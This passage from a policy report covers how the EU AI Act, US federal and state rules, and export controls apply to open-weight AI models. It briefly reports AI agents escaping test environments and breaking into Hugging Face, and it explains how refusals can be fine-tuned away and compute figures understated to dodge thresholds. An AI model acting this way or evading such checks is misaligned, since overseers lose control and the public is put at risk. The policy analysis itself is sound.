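The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token in training. The model uses roughly two (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use all their weights on every token. Many large open models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, so the calculation for those models should include only the weights in use.

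Take a model that uses 32 billion weights per token and trains on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

This is less than a third of the threshold. The figures are those Moonshot published for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights altogether. Counting all of them would give about 9 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model far over the line. Now take a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

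6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

The presumption applies to this one, and an open licence no longer excuses its developer from anything.

Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At the chip speed and 50 percent utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, that comes to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also below the threshold.

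These sums cover only the main training. The developer must add the computing used for later fine-tuning and for generating private training data, including data it discarded. Failed experiments and safety tests do not count. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations could be slightly over the threshold. A developer cannot restart the count by giving the model a new version number, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large pretraining run as the same model. By that reading, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a post-trained version of Kimi K3, is the same model as Kimi K3.

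### Why compute is a weak proxy for risk

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a developer can tell before training begins whether a model will exceed it, which no test of dangerous skills could show that early. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, so notice is often due before training starts.

Compute is a crude measure of danger, though. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it is even less directly related to risk. The formula would give the same number for the filtered and unfiltered models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, even though their knowledge of biological threats is very different. It also gives the same number whether a model is kept behind an API or released for anyone to download.

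Better training methods further weaken the link between computing and capability, since developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of capability while the threshold stays fixed. Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, weakens it too. The developer must count the computing used to generate private training examples, but not the computing used to train the larger model. A distilled model could therefore be very capable and stay well under the 10²⁵ threshold.

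The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. Counting users works better for a hosted service than for a file that people copy freely, so the case for designating an open-weight model would have to rest mainly on benchmarks.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards, such as trained refusals, make the model harmless. But it does consider how the developer selected the training data, so Tencent might cite its filtering of Hy4's training data as evidence that the model lacks certain skills.

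The Commission also says that "most advanced" is not a fixed level of capability. Suppose the model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations is eight months behind the best closed models. If the Commission agrees that it no longer ranks among the most advanced, the model leaves the class and its developer regains the open-source exemption. As with DeepSeek's tiers, the rules become less strict only because competitors have improved.

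### What the Code of Practice asks

Article 55 requires the developer of a model in the systemic-risk class to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The article sets no test scores or thresholds. Harmonised standards would normally supply that detail, but none exist for general-purpose models, so developers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

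A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to examine four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's policy covers nearly the same risks. For each risk, the signatory sets its own tiers and acceptance criteria in advance, with a safety margin, and may put the model on the market only if it judges the risks acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report on the model that explains its reasoning. Its safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and hostile fine-tuning, given how it plans to distribute the model. Refusals that a few hours of fine-tuning can remove should therefore count for very little as a safeguard in an open release.

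Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open weights are hard to monitor after release. It emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

A developer need not bring in outside evaluators for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have gone through the full assessment, and the developer must know it well enough to compare the two. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, bring a materially different danger, or differ in any other known way that would raise the risk. This test is stricter than the marginal-risk comparisons that OpenAI and Thinking Machines made, because a rival's model is not a valid baseline just because it is available. The test should also rule out using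 a hosted model as the reference for an open one, since releasing the weights is itself a difference that raises the risk.

The code exempts a developer from protecting its model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. The duty also ends once the developer publishes its own model's weights. Both exceptions are reasonable because a thief would gain little.

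The code supplies most of the five parts of a release standard. It defines the property and much of the measurement, names a consequence, and brings in outside evaluators. The developer still sets the threshold, though the AI Office can read it and object.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Google, Mistral and OpenAI all publish some open weights. The Commission's first list, from August 2025, also included IBM, Microsoft and the German company Aleph Alpha, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Christoph still described it as the most prominent holdout in May 2026. The first list included no Chinese developers, although Chinese companies now make most of the strongest open models.

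Signing the code brings no presumption of compliance, but signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow it, and perhaps to reduce a fine if they do. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in another way, such as by comparing their measures with the code's, and can expect more questions and requests for access. The Commission could also make the code generally valid throughout the EU by a formal act, or write common specifications if standards it had requested were not delivered.

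### The powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market, or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer an information request can bring a fine on its own.

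Of the Commission's powers, evaluation works best on weights people have already downloaded. The Commission has to ask for access to a closed model, but it can download an open one and test it as an attacker would, including after fine-tuning. It still needs the developer's help to learn what was in the training data or what earlier tests showed.

A recall is nearly useless once people have downloaded the model's weights. The Commission could order the developer to take down its official copy and stop its hosted service, which would slow the model's spread among law-abiding companies, but private copies would still work. A fine might at least make other developers more careful.

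Restriction would be most effective before the weights are public, but it is unclear how far the Commission's powers extend at that stage. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the Act's definition excludes models in research and development before they go on the market, so whether the duties apply to them is debatable. The Commission has a clearer basis to act when developers sell hosted access first, because the model is then on the market while its weights are still private. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that period lasted 12 days. Stan reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July.

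### Developers outside the EU

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Testing a foreign open model is no harder than testing a European one, but enforcing an order against its developer is. A foreign developer does not need a representative in the EU if its model is open and below the systemic-risk class, so officials may have no one there to contact. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, the developer must appoint a representative.

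A fine is effective against a company with European offices, customers or bank accounts. Christoph estimates that a fine of 3 percent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. A Chinese laboratory that earns nothing in Europe could ignore a €15 million fine, just as researchers in China could ignore a California court's judgment over the Llama licence. The Commission could still ask hosting sites to remove the model's weights, though the guidelines do not class those sites as providers.

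A developer can also try to stay out of the EU market. The Commission accepts this only if the developer clearly excludes both distribution and use there, including use inside other companies' products. Llama 4's exclusion of Europeans may not meet this condition, because Meta lets them use products that others build with the model. If a developer does meet it, anyone who sells a product in the EU that contains the model becomes the model's provider.

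### Companies that modify a model

A company that changes someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a third is 6 × 10²⁴. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

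A company that passes the threshold must document its changes, and its copyright and training-data duties apply only to the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the safety duties, and it faces the same evaluations, recalls and fines as any other provider.

Hardly anyone who modifies a model will exceed the compute threshold. The strongest attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment used 300 million tokens. On a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, that much fine-tuning would take about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/30,000 of the threshold. Someone could remove a model's refusals, train it on dangerous biology and publish the result while staying far below the threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently qualify and describes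 the criterion as forward-looking.

Because the one-third rule is only an indication, the Commission could still argue that anyone who removes a model's safeguards changes its systemic risk enough to become a provider. But the Commission's reason for the rule suggests that it would be better to hold the original developer responsible. Under the rule, whoever makes a large modification is responsible because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen so great a change. A change that takes little compute is easy to foresee, which implies that the original developer should have allowed for it before publishing the model. In practice, worst-case testing by the original developer matters far more than any duty on those who later modify the model.

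### Enforcement so far

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office took the first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent information requests to providers, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission did not publish the full list. The recipients may well include developers of open models.

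The Commission's publicly known pressure has fallen mainly on closed models. Asked about OpenAI's runaway agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The nearest thing to action on open-weight models is a testing programme. In October the EU was examining Chinese open-weight models to learn their capabilities and limits, according to Chang (2026, *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*). The formal guidance still dates from July 2025.

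Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 also have extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027. The extension covers Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cutoff.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk systems and adding two prohibited practices. It did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, so the exemption and its limit work as before. Who supervises a system built on an open model depends partly on who built the system. The AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company made the system and the model inside it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If a hospital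 supplier builds a tool on weights it downloaded from someone else, a national authority will usually supervise the tool.

### Objections from both sides

In 2023, before the Act was final, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and others argued that rules written with large companies in mind could burden volunteers and small teams who share components in public, and they asked for proportionate duties. The exemption met much of that request. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) describes full or partial relief for models made for research or released under a free licence. Preparing the copyright policy and training summary still takes work, which is harder for a small group without a lawyer than for Google.

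The largest open models pose a more serious difficulty. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, but after release they can neither see how people use the model nor change the copies people have downloaded. A cautious company might keep its weights private because it concludes that it could never comply after releasing them. Meta made a related complaint when it refused to sign the code, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The objection has some weight, but the difficulty comes partly from open release itself rather than from the law. A developer that cannot reduce a serious risk after release has good reason to deal with it beforehand, and the code encourages developers to do so.

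Safety groups worry more about enforcement of the Act than about its text. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, urged EU leaders to use every available measure, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the heaviest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results. Pour Demain had called for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 in an earlier report, which Christoph cites.

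Outsiders can check only part of what an open model's developer declares about training compute. Anyone with the file can count the weights and see how many the model uses per token, which gives one of the two numbers in the formula for training compute. The file does not record the other number, which is how many tokens the developer trained on. A developer that wanted to stay under the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations could understate that figure, and the Commission would need training records, chip purchases or an unexpectedly high test score to find out.

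## United States: open models outside the federal review

In the EU, a developer loses the exemption for open models once its model is advanced enough to pose systemic risk. The US government also leaves open models out of its review of new AI systems, reportedly no matter how capable they are. The review is voluntary and concerns hacking ability. The White House has kept the rules private, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from people who attended a briefing in August 2026.

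### The 2024 advice to monitor

NTIA considered three policies in its 2024 report on open weights. The government could restrict publication, for example by banning the release of certain weights, licensing the companies that receive them or requiring a staged release. It could leave the market alone or promote open models through subsidies and purchasing. Or it could monitor the models and build the capacity to respond if some became dangerous.

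NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* gives arguments for and against restriction. Restriction could make it harder for attackers to adapt models trained on biological data, and for rival states to build on American work. But it would also hamper safety research and push investment abroad, and it would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. A badly drawn rule could also miss models that people use for harm. The image generators used to make child abuse material were well below the 10 billion weights at which a model counted as "dual-use". Some commenters added that publishing weights is protected speech, as some courts have held for source code, though legal scholars disagree. A hands-off policy would burden developers least but would leave the government with little understanding of the risks.

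In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA recommended monitoring open weights rather than restricting them "at this time". It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it, and wanted to keep open the option of restricting certain classes of weights later if evidence showed "unacceptable risk". That evidence could come from developers' data, independent audits, standardised tests or signs of harm in the economy and society. NTIA did not say how much evidence would be enough, and left the government to set the threshold.

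The government has set up much of the testing. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has examined leading Chinese open models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Trump administration's national AI plan combined support for open models with evaluations and national security assessments, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary by the policy database AGORA.

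The government's ability to act is much less developed. CAISI could show that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, but by then anyone could download the model. The government has also never published a level of risk at which it would try to stop an open release.

### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking skills, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Trump gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered after consulting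 other officials.

Under the same order, a developer can ask whether its unreleased model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The developer may also help choose those partners. This resembles the first step in Thinking Machines' staged release, since the partners are supposed to use the model to strengthen their defences. Trump expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for publishing a model. The order does not mention open weights.

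The exemption came with the voluntary framework that officials showed to AI companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report from that day, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, an article for the Wall Street Journal, reports that the relevant capabilities are in cybersecurity and hacking, and that officials judge them by benchmarks. His sources expected the review to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX.

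Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). It may not be permanent, since officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the review, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

It is unclear how the exemption works before a release, when a review would be most useful. Every model begins with private weights, so whether an unreleased model is "open" depends on its developer's plans. A company could avoid the review by announcing that it will publish the weights. It could also sell hosted access first, as Moonshot did for 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the model would be closed at launch and open soon afterwards. The leaked terms don't specify how officials would treat such a model.

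Alder's biology model would be outside the review because Alder wants to publish the weights, and because the classified tests measure hacking ability, not whether a model helps someone make a virus.

### Working under a secret standard

At the August meeting, officials let companies read the framework but not scan or photograph it, so even attendees have had to rely on memory. In a second Axios report titled *Scoop* (9 September 2026), a source described the government's definition of a covered model by saying that companies know when they are making one, "you know what I mean". Companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

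Suppose Alder also builds a closed model that solves 70 percent of the tasks on a public hacking test, while the best available model solves 75 percent. Alder cannot tell whether its model is state-of-the-art, because the term could mean the best or close to it. It cannot run the NSA's test, which is classified. It can ask for a decision, but the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for an answer and provides for sharing results with developers only "as appropriate". A developer also has little ability to challenge the decision, because the record is classified and the standard is undefined.

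If Alder then launches the model, a customer such as a hospital cannot tell whether the NSA found it to be below the threshold, whether officials tested it and were satisfied, or whether Alder never submitted it. The final framework also had no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by unreleased models, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

Companies that were not at the meeting know even less. Semafor reported industry concern that these companies might not volunteer for a review they do not understand. Nolan (2026) found in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that developers of open models are unsure whether they could submit a model for review. Some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exemption spares these developers a review but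 may also deny them a way to show that their models are safe.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives the example of an administration that chooses one political party, but not the other, as a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

Groups on the left and right have asked the White House to release the text of its AI framework. The conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which argues that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request, according to *Left-right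 coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The White House had still not released the framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*.

### The case for secrecy

Officials have a good reason to classify the test. Questions that measure whether a model can break into a defended network may describe real weaknesses, and publishing them would make the test easier to game. Companies that hand over an unreleased model also want to protect their trade secrets.

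Keeping the whole framework secret is harder to justify on these grounds, because it isn't classified. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the government does not have to broadcast every unclassified document. Mitchell reports two further defences: national security, and that the document is still changing. The second has some force, since a company might build its plans around a rule that officials soon revise. But governments often publish documents marked as drafts.

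Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation, accepts that the benchmark may need to be secret but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". The coalition also allows for withholding some portions. It seems right to keep only the test's details secret. The government could withhold the questions and even the exact pass mark while publishing which dangers it tests for, which models it covers, who decides, how long the decision takes and what happens to a model that fails. This would let developers tell whether to apply while revealing very little to attackers.

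### The case for the exemption

Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two likely reasons for leaving out open models. One is that a safety review would be ineffective, since anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. That is true of a review that only checks refusals, but not of worst-case testing. The ease of removing safeguards is a reason to do that testing before release.

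The other, stronger reason is competition with China. The administration wants American companies to build more open models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has said that the government is "extremely interested" in ways to build American open-source AI and wants the whole world to prefer it. In August an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argued that people will judge American leadership by whether the country builds a strong open ecosystem, not by a single frontier model. A 30-day review would be a real burden on a company that gives its weights away, especially if its Chinese rivals face no such delay.

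A review of American open models would also do nothing about Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on companies that want to cooperate with Washington. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that officials had considered an alternative the year before, which would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The rule would have applied to commercial hosts but not to people who run the weights on their own machines.

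If the best American open model is about six months behind the closed frontier, as Raschka estimated in December, the government will usually have already reviewed a closed model with similar skills. However, officials learn from that review only that the skills exist, not whether the public is ready to have them without a host's filters and account bans.

Hedlin opposes a ban on open models. He instead wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, paid only when they deliver open models that meet set criteria for performance and safety. He also argues that the United States and China would find it easier to agree on safety rules if both had frontier open models to which the rules would apply. His plan would give developers a reason to meet a standard without stopping anyone from publishing models. Someone would still have to write the safety criteria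 and make them public, because companies could hardly compete for the money without knowing them.

A voluntary review of American open models would be compatible with all of this. The government could test the models' weights within a few days and give smaller companies help they could not otherwise afford. The competitive argument is a better case for a fast, cheap review than for no review.

### Two Anthropic models withdrawn

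In June the government showed how much power it has over a hosted model. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and an American official confirmed that the department had sent the letter ordering it. Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that Anthropic disabled all access to both models late that evening. Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud service to cut off users in every region, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

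The government did not publish this order either. Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned.

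On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model widely on 9 July after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is therefore voluntary "in name only". The order's ban on mandatory licensing makes that hard to prove in law, but companies that saw a rival lose its two best products in one evening have a strong reason to volunteer.

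Nothing similar could have happened to an open-weight model. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, no order could have retrieved the copies that people of any nationality had already downloaded.

The reported exemption is difficult to defend on safety grounds because officials have chosen not to review open models in advance, when that review is their only safeguard against a mistake. They do review closed models in advance, even though they can have a closed model withdrawn the same day if they get it wrong.

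### What the White House accord asks of Meta and Nvidia

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

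The signatories agreed to work with independent auditors who assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force set them for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reports that a roadmap for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity is also due by the end of the year, and minimum standards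 for internal controls by the end of January. Reviews by company boards are also due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). There is no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

Press accounts of the accord mention no special terms for open weights, so Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights, seem to have the same duties as Anthropic, which keeps its weights private. Those duties fit hosted models better, because an auditor can monitor how people use Anthropic's models and how the company responds. Once Meta has published a model, its auditor can examine the original file but not what people do with the copies. The auditor would have to do the important checks before release, and none of the reported terms requires Meta to wait for the results. In October, Meta released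 Muse Spark Open before its own full evaluation report was ready.

The accord's test also does not cover the main danger of open weights, which is misuse after download. Alder's biology model could answer accurately and refuse dangerous requests, exactly as its designers intended, until a stranger fine-tuned it. The promise about unintended hacking responded to agents that escaped from test environments, and it does not cover a user who downloads a model in order to hack. The roadmap could fill some of this gap if Meta and Nvidia use it to commit to worst-case testing or data filtering before publication.

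Amazon and Thinking Machines, both important developers, did not sign, so they are not even morally bound. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open model in Raschka's December ranking.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have gone further than the federal government by requiring frontier developers to publish their safety rules. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not exempt open models. It counts a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes a public download.

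The high threshold leaves out many open models. The developer of the example model in the previous section, which was trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would have full duties in Europe and none under SB 53. By the estimates in that section, gpt-oss and Kimi K2 are even further below the threshold. Someone who removes the safeguards from a larger model would not be covered either, unless their own computing passed the threshold.

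California requires large developers above the threshold to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and address catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new model. The state does not decide how safe a model has to be, so a developer could choose a lenient limit. But the limit would be public, and the state could fine the developer up to $1 million for breaking it. This lets outsiders check a company against its own published rule, while nobody can check a model against the federal rule in the same way.

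Two details of SB 53 matter particularly for open weights. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, a duty that ends on publication. When they assess catastrophic risk, they may leave out information that is already publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source isn't another large AI model, so a developer could cite a textbook but not Kimi K2. This rule is stricter than the comparisons that OpenAI and Thinking Machines made, and it would prevent developers from justifying each new release by pointing to the last one.

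New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a true release condition, but a vague one, and the final law dropped it in favour of California's approach.

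Reporting deadlines are less effective for open models than for hosted ones, because a developer that cannot see how people use its weights may learn of an incident from news reports. The state laws have gaps for closed models too. Axios reported in September that they did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. In California, for instance, a developer must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury.

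Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own limits; California and New York don't require an independent check of this. The company could then restrict access to a hosted model. If the weights were open, though, the audit could come as much as a year after they were published, so it would mainly affect the company's next release.

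## Export controls on weights in the United States and China

The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 was an export control, a rule that restricts sharing a technology based on who receives it and where they are. Such controls work best on weights that a company keeps private and sends to chosen customers. They are harder to apply to a public release, because the company doesn't choose who receives the weights and American law generally exempts information that anyone can obtain. In October 2026 China proposed instead to treat publishing a powerful model's weights as an export, though one that would normally be approved quickly.

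### Licences and the exemption for published information

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. An American company checks whether its product is on a government control list, then considers the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Some combinations require a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. If the list included Alder's biology model, Alder might be able to send the weights to a vaccine laboratory in Japan without a licence, need a licence for one in India, and be refused a licence for a Chinese army institute. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so Alder might need a licence before letting a Chinese engineer in its California office access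 the weights.

BIS's regulations don't cover most technology and software that someone has made available to the public without limits on sharing it further. Posting a file on the internet is enough. If Alder offered controlled weights as a gated download, only to vetted foreign researchers who promised to keep them private, it could need a licence for each researcher, even though it would need none to release the same weights to everyone.

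The exemption is practical, since a licence cannot keep a public file from anyone. It also avoids a conflict with free speech. In the 1990s the government controlled exports of encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his source code. He won early rulings, and in 2000 the government began letting developers publish such code if they emailed officials a notice. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech.

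An article on the law and policy site Just Security argues against export controls on open models because developers would have to check the identity of every recipient, which would end open access, and because the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

### The withdrawn American rule

The Biden administration issued the first American export rule written for AI model weights in January 2025, in its last days. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that sending such a model abroad, even to an ally, made China more likely to obtain it. The rule still let many companies from close allies receive weights without an individual licence.

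BIS exempted published weights, judging at the time that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption for leaving most open development outside the controls. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

Under the rule, a company that had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would probably have needed a licence to install it in a customer's data centre in Brazil. If BIS had refused, the company could have published the weights instead, and the customer could have downloaded them.

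The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. That left no general American control on exporting weights, but the Commerce Department can still send an order to a single company, as it did to Anthropic. That order was legally unusual because BIS had long advised that letting a foreigner use software on an American server does not count as exporting it. The department had revoked the order by early July 2026, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities.

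### Control points after publication

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a developer has published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is something that users need and that a government can make suppliers withhold. Published weights no longer qualify, but the computing power needed to run them might.

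In November 2026 BIS began requiring data centres to get a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also extended licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass the chips on.

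This could slow a Chinese developer that trains new models on rented chips abroad, or a company that wants to run thousands of copies of an existing model. It would do much less to hinder a small group of criminals, who could buy their own machines or, if they were outside China, rent a server without being subject to the rule.

The US government could also order American cloud companies not to run a particular open model for certain foreign customers. Those customers would keep the weights but would need time and money to find a foreign host or buy their own hardware.

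Export controls are less useful for keeping Chinese models out of the United States, because they regulate what leaves the country. Z.ai has been on an American trade blacklist since January 2025, so American companies need a licence to supply it with controlled technology, but Americans can still download its GLM-5.3 model. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for Chinese companies allegedly training on the outputs of American models. The article opposes a ban, as the industry campaign does, but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

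### What China proposed in October 2026

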